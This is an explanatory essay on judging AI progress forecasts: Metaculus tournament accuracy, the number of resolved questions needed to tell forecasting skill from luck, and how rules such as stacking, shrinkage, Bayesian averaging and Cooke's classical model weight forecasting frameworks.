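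In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, although that could easily have been chance.

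The overestimates may be weak evidence about AI progress. Most of the computing questions were about the TOP500, a list of supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations, not for training AI. The number of new papers over six months can depend on conference deadlines. Metaculus's benchmark forecasts, probably the most relevant ones, were too low, but averaging all 69 questions could make Metaculus look unbiased.

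Accuracy in this tournament was poor by Metaculus's standards. On the site's version of the log score for numerical questions, a forecast that spreads probability evenly scores 0, and higher is better. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for Metaculus.

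About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread of probability across the possible outcomes, which is better than it sounds. A forecaster who knows the exact probability of every total of two dice will beat an even spread on only two rolls in three, because the less likely totals come up a third of the time.

Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the time between closing and resolution grew from under a year to about two years. Questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts either, although all of them had at least 25. An earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, answered by top users and AI safety experts, had 34 resolved questions. Its forecasts showed no bias, and their average score on numerical questions was 1.77, far better than the tournament's. But only 11 of the 34 questions were numerical, and they may have been easier than the tournament's.

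No one seems to have published a comparable score for real-money markets on AI questions alone. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. A market that is well calibrated across all topics may therefore not be well calibrated on AI.

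The mix of forecasters on these platforms is also changing. People made the forecasts in the Metaculus analyses, and most of the questions resolved before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were probably as accurate as skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. If agents come to supply many of a platform's forecasts, its record from 2023 will describe a different group of forecasters.

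### The record on AI questions

The two larger Metaculus sets overlap, so adding their question totals would count some questions twice. The time horizons are the approximate time between forecast and outcome.

| Source | Resolved AI questions | Time horizon | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 4 highlighted results | 2 to 3 years | Too little progress, especially among superforecasters |
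| Steinhardt's contests | MATH and MMLU, plus a follow-up contest | 1 to 2 years | Too little progress |
| AI Digest survey | 10 | 1 year | Benchmarks mixed, revenue too low, public concern too high |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2 that look too low before their deadline | About 8 to 13 months | Too little progress |
| AI Impacts surveys | Several milestones, with no full score | Years to decades | Too late on essays and simple questions, too early on laundry |
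| Metaculus AI Progress Tournament | 69 | Under 1 year to about 2 years | Benchmarks too low, computing power and papers too high |
| Earlier Metaculus series | 34 | Up to about 3 years | No clear bias |
| All Metaculus AI questions to 2023 | 152 | Varied | Not analysed |
| Real-money markets | No separate score for AI | – | Unknown |

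## How many resolved questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

It takes hundreds of independent questions to tell apart two forecasting frameworks that differ only slightly in skill. The largest scored set of AI forecasts, from Metaculus, has 152 questions, and comparisons between groups such as experts and superforecasters usually have far fewer. AI questions are also not independent, because a single advance can settle many of them at once.

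### The basic calculation

Suppose two frameworks give probabilities for the same yes-or-no questions. The average difference between their Brier scores on each question estimates the true gap between the frameworks, but luck can make it too high or too low. If the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n independent questions has a standard error (its typical distance from the true gap) of σ/√n.

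Researchers usually set two requirements for such a comparison. If the frameworks are equally good, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time, which means ignoring any average difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. If one framework really is better, the test should detect this 80% of the time. For that, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives:

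n = (2.8 × σ / gap)²

With a true gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15, n is (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21², or about 440 questions.

These inputs are realistic. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that the standard deviation due to luck is no larger than the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two sets of probabilities. A figure of 0.15 therefore suits frameworks whose probabilities typically differ by about 15 percentage points. On the four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted from its 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters differed by 16 points on this measure.

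If one framework always gives the true probability and the other is always 15 points off, the expected gap is about 0.02 (0.15² = 0.0225). Forecasts 15 points apart can produce a much larger gap when both err in the same direction. If the true probability is 80% and the forecasts are 45% and 30%, the expected gap is 0.13.

The number of questions falls quickly as the gap grows:

| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed (σ = 0.15) |
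|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1,760 |
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.05 | about 71 |
| 0.10 | about 18 |
| 0.15 | about 8 |

MacKay had a personal reason to study the problem, having won a 2010 contest in the mathematics department at the University of York to forecast the 64 matches of the football World Cup. The winning margin was 0.002, over a colleague who had copied bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin exceeds about 0.02, so MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck. The contest could rank the top 15 to 20 players confidently only to within three to five places.

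Unequal weights can do more good than harm even without a statistically significant difference between frameworks, as long as the person choosing them identifies the better framework often enough. In the earlier example of two climate models with independent errors, that meant picking the better model more than three-quarters of the time. With a true gap of 0.02, the better framework comes out ahead three-quarters of the time after only about 26 independent questions. Some AI records look long enough by this looser standard, but only if their questions are independent.

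### When one event settles many questions

Better language models can raise scores on a mathematics test, a reading test and a programming test in the same year. A framework that expected fast progress then gains on all three, although only one thing happened. The effective sample size corrects for this. It is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

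n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the score differences on any two questions. Every question counts in full if ρ is 0, and the whole set counts as one question if ρ is 1.

Even a weak correlation makes a big difference. At ρ = 0.1, 38 questions, the number that have resolved from the 2022 tournament, are worth about 8. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps:

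| Resolved questions | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 28 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 152 | 61 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If the average correlation between questions is ρ, the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many questions there are. A set of correlated questions can therefore provide as much information as 440 independent ones only if their average correlation is below about 0.002.

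There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for AI frameworks, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The true value may be lower for the tournament's 38 questions, because they covered several unrelated subjects, and is probably higher for questions about language models alone.

With 8 effective questions, the standard error is 0.15/√8, or 0.053. A framework that is truly better by 0.02 would come out ahead only about 65% of the time, well short of three-quarters. If the 38 questions were independent, it would come out ahead 79% of the time. A seemingly negligible correlation between questions can therefore make a record too unreliable to use.

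Adding questions with separate causes helps much more than adding questions with the same cause. For example, 150 questions in one batch with a correlation of ρ = 0.1 provide as much information as about 9 independent questions. Ten unrelated batches of 15, with the same correlation inside each batch, would provide as much as about 62. A scorer who wants a longer record should look for different years and different kinds of progress before adding another benchmark.

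### Four AI results, scored two ways

The four highlighted AI results show how much this affects the weights. For each, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had given to what happened. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the experts' forecasts.

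| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. With equal starting weights, the experts' weight would rise to 65/66, or about 98%.

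But all four results may reflect the same fact, that language models improved quickly. In that case, a scorer should count the evidence once, using the geometric mean of the four ratios, which is 2.8 in the experts' favour. That gives the experts a weight of about 74% and the superforecasters about 26%, up from less than 2% under the first calculation.

Assuming independence also means multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities, which implies that they saw about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results happening. Few of them would have agreed with that. Someone who thought the results would all happen or all fail to happen could have put the chance of all four as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the individual probabilities. The equivalent for the experts is 8.6%. Using these figures, the evidence favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, and the experts' weight would be 79%.

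The right answer is probably between the extremes. A scorer might count the three benchmarks as one piece of evidence and the Olympiad milestone, which AI systems reached later, as another. This gives a ratio of about 10 to 1 and a weight of 91%. The scores don't show which grouping is right, so using the formula still requires a judgement about what caused the results.

The four highlighted results were among the tournament's main surprises, and in each case AI had achieved more than expected. Choosing questions this way favours whoever expected fast progress, which is another reason to prefer the lower weights.

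### The winner's curse

Comparing many frameworks makes luck more of a problem. Suppose ten equally skilled frameworks each have a record worth 8 independent questions. After removing the luck that affects all ten equally, each framework's score on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, so its average score has a standard error of 0.053. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top scorer will therefore look about 0.08 better than average by chance, and the bottom scorer about 0.08 worse.

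That lead is four times as large as the 0.02 gap in the earlier example. The top performer has usually been lucky as well as good, so its lead tends to shrink on new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If one of the ten really were better than the others by 0.02, it would finish first only about 17% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten were equal.

The best entry's lucky lead grows as more entries are compared. With 50 equally skilled entries, the best would look about 0.12 better than average. A scorer could easily reach 50 by entering every version of every model along with each forecaster's personal adjustments. Longer records reduce the lead. With 440 effective questions, it falls to about 0.01 among ten frameworks. When the record is short, the usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves the weights part of the way back towards equality.

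### Why bold forecasters top short contests

Forecasters whose probabilities are too extreme benefit more from good luck. Their scores are worse on average but also vary more, and in a large field somebody's errors will happen to match events.

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 300 players and 100 questions. The true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each player's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random on each question. That amount ranged evenly from zero for the best player to 30 percentage points for the worst.

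In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate player usually won. A player who was off by 10 points had a 78% chance of beating one who was off by 15, and a 92% chance of beating one who was off by 20. But the winner of the whole contest was most often around the 100th most accurate player, and the most accurate players never won.

This happened because the best players all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same scores. The players who were off by about 10 points made different errors from one another. Most of them scored worse than the best players, but a few scored better because their errors mostly moved their forecasts towards what happened.

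Aldous gives a case in which every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets an average Brier score of exactly 0.25. Another forecaster says 40% or 60% at random and has an expected score of 0.26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions. With ten such random forecasters, there is about an 80% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster.

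The paradox weakens when nobody is close to perfect. As Aldous increased everyone's errors, the more accurate players became the most likely winners again, although the very best still won less often than most people would expect. Aldous acknowledges that the model treats players' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters look at the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

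Another version of the simulation is closer to AI forecasting. Half the players gave probabilities that were systematically too high, and the other half too low. Accurate players tended to win when about as many events happened as their probabilities implied. When outcomes leaned one way, some of the players biased in that direction came out ahead. Benchmark results have similarly leaned towards fast progress for several years.

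Incentives can add to the problem. MacKay points out that if only first place earns a prize, players in second or third have reason to gamble near the end by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. A scheme that gave almost all the weight to the top framework would tempt forecasters to do the same, if they cared about influence.

#### Correct calls of extreme events

Correctly predicting an extreme outcome can even be a sign of poor overall accuracy. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) compared economists' success at predicting extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy, using forecasts collected by The Wall Street Journal. The data covered roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). An outcome counted as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction.

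Denrell (2013) wrote in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the economist with the best record on extreme outcomes had by far the worst record overall, while the most accurate economists stayed close to conventional wisdom. This is because some forecasters overreact to whatever signals they see, so they predict extreme events more often and are more likely to have predicted the ones that occur.

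In an invented example, an unusual event happens once in 20 questions. A careful forecaster gives it a 5% chance every time, while a bold one gives it 40%.

| Forecaster | Brier score when the event happens | Brier score when it does not | Average over 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (5%) | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Bold (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Anyone who looked only at the question where the event happened would choose the bold forecaster, whose average score is more than three times as bad.

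Three years is a short period, so luck could have affected the economists' overall rankings too. But Denrell and Fang derived the same pattern from a formal model and found it in two laboratory experiments, so the pattern in those three years is less likely to be due to chance.

Their finding does not mean that forecasters who expected rapid AI progress have poor judgement, because fast progress has surprised people repeatedly, whereas the economists' extreme outcomes were rare. It is useful to check whether those forecasters also did well when little happened. The tournament's experts did not do well in climate technology, where they forecast more progress than occurred.

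A short record can also make forecasters who never expect anything unusual look better than they are. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Forecasters who say roughly 0% will look better than those who say 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. Even then, the correct forecast scores only slightly better on the Brier score, where lower is better. Over 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, forecasting 2% gives a total of 0.98, and forecasting 0% gives 1. The log score would penalise a forecast of 0% infinitely, but only after the catastrophe.

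### Large differences are easier to detect

A contest needs fewer than 440 questions if its participants differ a lot. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Sceptics had argued that political forecasts were accurate only when people's preconceptions happened to match events. If so, people who did well on one set of questions should have had no advantage on the next.

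In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews how many questions it takes to tell skill from luck. One analysis randomly split each of 515 Good Judgment forecasters' questions into two halves, averaging about 21 questions each. The correlation between people's accuracy on the two halves was about 0.75. If differences in accuracy were due only to luck, it would have been close to zero.

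The figure of 0.75 fits the sample-size formula and implies that about 30 shared questions would be enough to distinguish a forecaster one standard deviation better than average from one a standard deviation worse than average, again with 80% power at the 5% level. The estimate is rough because it treats luck as independent across people and questions. It is far below 440 because the volunteers differed so much in skill.

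But random halves cover the same period. Someone who expects little to change will do well on both halves of a quiet year, even if the next year is different. Comparing one season with the next is a harder test, and the correlations were lower, at 0.37 and 0.44 for people's ranks on the Brier score. For traders' ranks by earnings in prediction markets, they were only 0.25 and 0.18. Ranking traders by profit therefore seems less reliable for finding skill than scoring their probabilities.

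A later tournament gave similar results. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared 326 volunteers' accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve with their accuracy on the next 94. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the accuracy measure. The volunteers chose which questions to answer and on average answered only 14, which left a lot of room for luck. The correlation is evidence of real skill, but even at 0.4, someone who is one standard deviation above average in the first period should expect to be only about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the second.

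Past accuracy is still one of the best guides to future accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a June 2026 study of forecasting tournaments, found that forecasters' past accuracy predicted their accuracy in the current season better than any measure based on their written explanations. This held whether the researchers included everyone or only people with at least five or ten forecasts in each season.

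Identifying the best forecasters takes more questions than finding a general pattern. The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters from the top 2% of performers after seasons of about nine months and over 100 questions. Roughly 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

Luck alone would have left far fewer superforecasters at the top. But the project also put them in elite teams, and Mellers and colleagues report that teamwork made forecasters more accurate, so some of the repeated success may have come from the teams rather than from the skill that got people selected. Aldous also questioned the project's assumption that a high rank is strong evidence of ability.

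### Are AI frameworks more like people or groups?

These results support weighting AI frameworks by their record only if the frameworks differ from one another as much as individual volunteers do. The weakest frameworks might differ that much. It would take only about 18 independent questions to detect a framework whose Brier score was 0.10 worse than the others'. A scorer could therefore have good reason to reduce the weight of a very bad framework long before it could rank the good ones.

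But surveys and platforms combine many people's forecasts, which averages out much of the variation between individuals. If two frameworks are as similar in accuracy as the groups in the 2022 tournament, telling them apart will take many more resolved questions than identifying superforecasters did.

The Good Judgment Project's tournament had 481 questions over four seasons, covering many countries and kinds of event, and the questions stayed open for about three months on average. AI forecasting frameworks have far fewer questions in common, and many of those questions depend on the same few models.

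Researchers have ways to assess human forecasters from a shorter record. Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence tests helped predict accuracy before much performance data was available. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025) describes a one-hour test that explained 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. A test like this could help select the members of an expert panel, but it can't assess a trend line or a compute model.

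Another shortcut, which requires no resolved questions, is to measure how close each person's forecasts are to the group's consensus. In the Good Judgment data, closeness to the consensus on one set of questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on another. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the method assumes the consensus is unbiased. For AI benchmarks, the consensus has often been too low, so the method would have penalised some frameworks that turned out to be right.

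## How would weights be computed from a short record, and would they beat equal weights?

Several standard rules can compute weights from as few as ten scored questions. Whether those weights beat equal ones depends on how much the frameworks differ in skill, how stable the differences are, and how many independent questions the record contains. In studies of expert panels, weights based on test questions have usually beaten equal weights. In economic forecasting, simple averages are hard to beat, and results for COVID-19 forecasts were mixed. The AI record is more like the records in economics and COVID-19 forecasting than those of the expert panels.

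### An example record

Suppose four frameworks have answered ten questions about whether AI would reach some milestone by a deadline. AI reached six of the milestones in time and missed four. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each framework gave one probability to all six milestones that AI reached and one to all four that it missed.

| Framework | Probability for the six that happened | Probability for the four that did not | Average Brier score | Total log score |
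|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 70% | 0.202 | −5.45 |
| Moderate | 70% | 60% | 0.198 | −5.81 |
| Slow | 40% | 20% | 0.232 | −6.39 |
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 0.240 | −6.73 |

Fast overestimates progress. Its probabilities average 82%, but only 60% of the events happened. Slow underestimates progress, with an average of 32%. Moderate has the best Brier score and Fast has the best log score, so which framework looks best depends on the score used.

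### Inverse-error weights

Bates and Granger suggested in 1969 that forecasters weight each method in inverse proportion to its past squared errors. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the general formula:

weight of framework i = (1/Eᵢ) / (1/E₁ + 1/E₂ + …)

Eᵢ is the sum of the framework's squared errors, which for yes-or-no questions is its total Brier score. The totals here are 2.02, 1.98, 2.32 and 2.40, so Fast and Moderate get weights of 27% each, and Slow and Constant get 23% each.

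These weights are almost equal because much of every framework's Brier score comes from the events being hard to predict. The weights can be made more unequal by raising each total to a power k before inverting it. Setting k to 0 gives equal weights, and a large k gives nearly all the weight to the framework with the lowest total, much as a small σ_D does in the climate scheme ClimWIP.

Bates and Granger also derived weights that are optimal in theory because they account for frameworks making the same mistakes. But for four frameworks, computing these weights requires estimating four error variances and six covariances, ten numbers in all, from ten questions. Wang and colleagues report that combinations that ignore the correlations have done better in practice. However, ignoring them gives two near-copies of one framework twice the influence they should have.

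### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging assumes one of the frameworks gives the true probabilities, and calculates how likely each is to be the right one. If all four start equally likely, each framework's weight is proportional to the product of the probabilities it gave to what happened. For Fast, the product is 0.9⁶ × 0.3⁴, or 0.0043. For Moderate, Slow and Constant, the products are 0.0030, 0.0017 and 0.0012. Dividing each product by the total gives weights of 42%, 30%, 16% and 12%.

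This calculation treats the questions as independent. If the ten questions carried only as much information as five independent ones, a scorer could take the square root of each product, which would give weights of 33%, 28%, 21% and 18%.

As the record grows, the weights concentrate on a single framework. If more questions resolved in the same pattern, Fast's weight would rise from 42% after ten questions to 70% after 30 and 97% after 100. Fast beats Moderate by an average of only 0.036 per question on the log score, but the probabilities multiply, so after 100 questions Fast would be ahead by about 36 to 1.

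Fast would get 97% of the weight even though its probabilities are clearly too high. The weights have to add up to 1, and the formula has no option for "none of these is right", so the least bad framework gets nearly all the weight. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain that when the true process is not among the candidates, Bayesian averaging eventually selects the candidate closest to it, meaning the one with the best expected log score. This applies to AI forecasting frameworks because they are all simplifications.

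### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead. Stacking looks for the weights whose combined forecast would have scored best on past questions. Under the log score, it maximises the sum over all questions of

ln(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the frameworks gave to what happened. Each probability has to come from a framework that had not yet seen the answer. Researchers who fit statistical models have to leave out one observation at a time to achieve this, but a forecast published in advance already qualifies.

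In the example, stacking gives Fast 64% of the weight, Slow 36%, and the other two none. The combined forecast is 72% for the events that happened and 52% for those that did not. Its total log score is −4.91, compared with −5.45 for Fast alone.

Slow gets a large weight despite its poor record because it does best on the questions where Fast does worst. Moderate has a better record than Slow but gets zero weight, because the mixture of Fast and Slow beats it on both kinds of question. Stacking therefore weights a framework by what it adds to the others, while Bayesian averaging weights it only by its own score.

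The score of −4.91 is too optimistic, because the weights were tested on the same ten questions used to choose them. Stacking's weights provably approach the best possible ones as the number of questions grows, but that offers little assurance with only ten.

### Shrinkage

A single outcome can change these weights a lot. The table shows how they would change if one of the six events had not happened. The last column is the combined forecast for a new question on which Fast gives 90%, Moderate 70%, Slow 40% and Constant 60%.

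| Rule | Fast | Moderate | Slow | Constant | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 65% |
| Inverse-error | 27% → 22% | 27% → 26% | 23% → 29% | 23% → 24% | 66% → 63% |
| Bayesian averaging | 42% → 9% | 30% → 25% | 16% → 50% | 12% → 16% | 72% → 55% |
| Stacking | 64% → 35% | 0% → 0% | 36% → 65% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 57% |
| Stacking with shrinkage | 33% → 27% | 20% → 20% | 27% → 33% | 20% → 20% | 66% → 63% |

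Under Bayesian averaging, one different outcome would make Slow the leader instead of Fast and lower the new forecast by 17 percentage points. Shrinkage reduces this instability by pulling the weights part of the way back towards equality:

shrunk weight = λ × fitted weight + (1 − λ) × equal weight

The last row of the table uses λ = 0.2, which moves the stacking weights 80% of the way to equal weights. The new forecast then changes by only about three points.

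A rough guide to λ comes from the standard formula for shrinking noisy averages:

λ = n / (n + n₀)

Here n is the number of independent questions, and n₀ is (σ_luck/σ_skill)², where σ_luck is the standard deviation of luck in the Brier score on a single question and σ_skill is the standard deviation of the frameworks' true average scores. If σ_luck is 0.15 and σ_skill is 0.024, n₀ is about 40, and ten questions give λ = 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. If the frameworks differed more in skill, n₀ would be smaller and the record would count for more.

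Correlation between questions limits how large λ can get. If the average correlation between AI questions is 0.1, any number of them provides at most as much information as ten independent questions. With n₀ at 40, the weights could then move at most a fifth of the way from equality.

Wang and colleagues describe more elaborate versions. One Bayesian method averages prior beliefs about the frameworks' errors with the observed errors, giving the observed errors more influence as they accumulate. Another removes the forecasts that add least and then shrinks the weights of the rest towards equality. This second method could suit a set of AI forecasts in which a few are clearly bad and the others are hard to tell apart.

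### Guarantees from online learning

Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies how to update weights as results come in. Some of its rules guarantee a limit on regret, which is how much worse the combined forecast scores in total than the framework that turns out to be best. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if a single breakthrough settles half the questions.

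The Hedge algorithm starts with equal weights. After each question, it multiplies each framework's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is a score between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, and η determines how quickly the weights react. For N frameworks and T questions, a suitable η guarantees that

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

The 2022 forecasting tournament has 38 resolved questions. With four frameworks and that many questions, Hedge's total Brier score is guaranteed to exceed the best framework's by no more than about 5.1, or roughly 0.13 a question. This limit is too loose to be useful. If the best framework averaged 0.15, Hedge could average about 0.28 and still be within the limit, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Bringing the limit down to 0.02 a question would take about 1,730 questions.

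The log score allows a much tighter guarantee. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayesian averaging after each question. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes is then the average of the four frameworks' probabilities for it. That average can't be less than a quarter of the best framework's probability, so the mixture's total log score is at most ln 4, or about 1.4, below the best framework's. Over 38 questions, that is at most 0.036 a question, about the difference between giving 60% and 58% to what happened.

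But neither guarantee implies a better score than equal weights. In the example, the updated Bayesian mixture has a total log score of −5.97, which is 0.52 worse than Fast and well within the limit. Equal weights do better, at −5.56, because the Bayesian mixture shifts weight towards one framework when a blend works better.

The guarantees also don't ensure that the best framework is any good, and they assume forecasters learn the answer to each question before making the next forecast. Someone who fits weights to questions from 2026 and uses them for a forecast about 2050 gets no feedback in between, so neither guarantee applies.

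### Cooke's classical model

The best evidence for performance weights comes from Roger Cooke's "classical model" for combining experts' judgements. Analysts have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. Each expert answers the questions of interest, plus about ten test questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert usually gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

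The model scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is a p-value, the probability that results would be at least as far from the expert's stated percentages as the actual results were, if those percentages were right. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

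Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. One true value falls below the first expert's 5th percentile, four between the 5th percentile and the median, four between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. This is close to what the percentiles imply, so the first expert's statistical accuracy is 0.83. The second expert's ranges are too narrow. Three true values fall below them and three above, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.0018. Even if the narrow ranges give the second expert three times the first's information score, the first expert gets about 150 times as much weight.

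Statistical accuracy therefore mostly determines the weights, and information mainly separates experts who are similarly accurate. In practice, one expert can receive all the weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. In 12 of them, the best-scoring combination was the same as a single expert's forecast.

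### Does the classical model work on new questions?

Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies when Colson and Cooke tested them on the same questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test because the weights were chosen to do well on those questions.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already asked how well Cooke's performance weights did on questions not used to compute them. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and scored the combined forecast on the removed question. In a sample of 14 earlier studies, performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily have been chance. Cooke (2008) replied that performance on questions left out of the weighting was the most important issue Clemen had raised.

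Cooke objected that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Both experts deserve equal weight, for a combined forecast of 50%. But if an analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined forecast rises to 68% for heads, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The objection is sound for a record this evenly balanced, although the example also shows how much one question can move the weights.

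Later researchers divided the test questions into larger groups, using one group to set the weights and the other to test them. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance of Cooke's classical model*, tried every possible division in 62 studies. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke used the same approach on their 33 newer studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights, and performance weights won in 26. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.1%.

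On new questions, the performance-weighted forecast's combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights, down from 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. Performance weighting also clearly failed in some cases. In a study labelled San Diego, it did better than equal weighting on the original questions but worse on new ones, whatever share of the questions was used to set the weights.

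An update by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, covered 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. The researchers tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel. Experts' performance varied far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts were consistently better than others.

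The winning weights in these studies are those with the higher product of statistical accuracy and information, the same measure used to set the performance weights. On new questions in the 49 studies, performance weights had lower statistical accuracy than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54), but they won because their ranges were much narrower. A planner who mainly wants to avoid surprises might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

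But performance weights also did well on a measure that does not reward narrow ranges. In the divisions that Eggstaff and colleagues tried, the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median 74% of the time. That figure covers 75 million predictions, but they reuse the same questions repeatedly, so it is much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

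### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have mostly found that weights that should be better in theory often do worse in practice than a simple average. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites a 2004 comparison by Stock and Watson in which the best weighting schemes were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. Wang and colleagues give a more recent example from the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, where an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

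Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out how much these errors cost. For two unbiased forecasts, with weights estimated independently of the forecasts being combined:

expected squared error = error with the average weights fixed + (variance of the weight) × (variance of the difference between the forecasts)

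Equal weights are fixed, so their second term is zero. Estimated weights beat equal ones only if the gain from better weights is larger than the second term.

In the earlier example of two climate models with expected squared errors of 1 and 2, equal weights give an error of 0.75 and the best weights give 0.67. The difference between the two forecasts has a variance of 3, so the gain of 0.083 disappears once the variance of the estimated weight reaches 0.083/3, or 0.028. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points.

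The number of past forecasts this takes depends on how different the two methods are. The figures below are approximate, use inverse-error weights, and assume independent, normally distributed errors.

| Squared error of better and worse method | Most that weighting could reduce the error | Past forecasts needed to match equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 11% | about 7 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.8% | about 120 |
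| 1 and 1.1 | 0.2% | about 440 |

A short record is enough to improve usefully on equal weights when one method has twice the squared error of the other, but when the methods are nearly equal in accuracy, even a long record yields almost no improvement.

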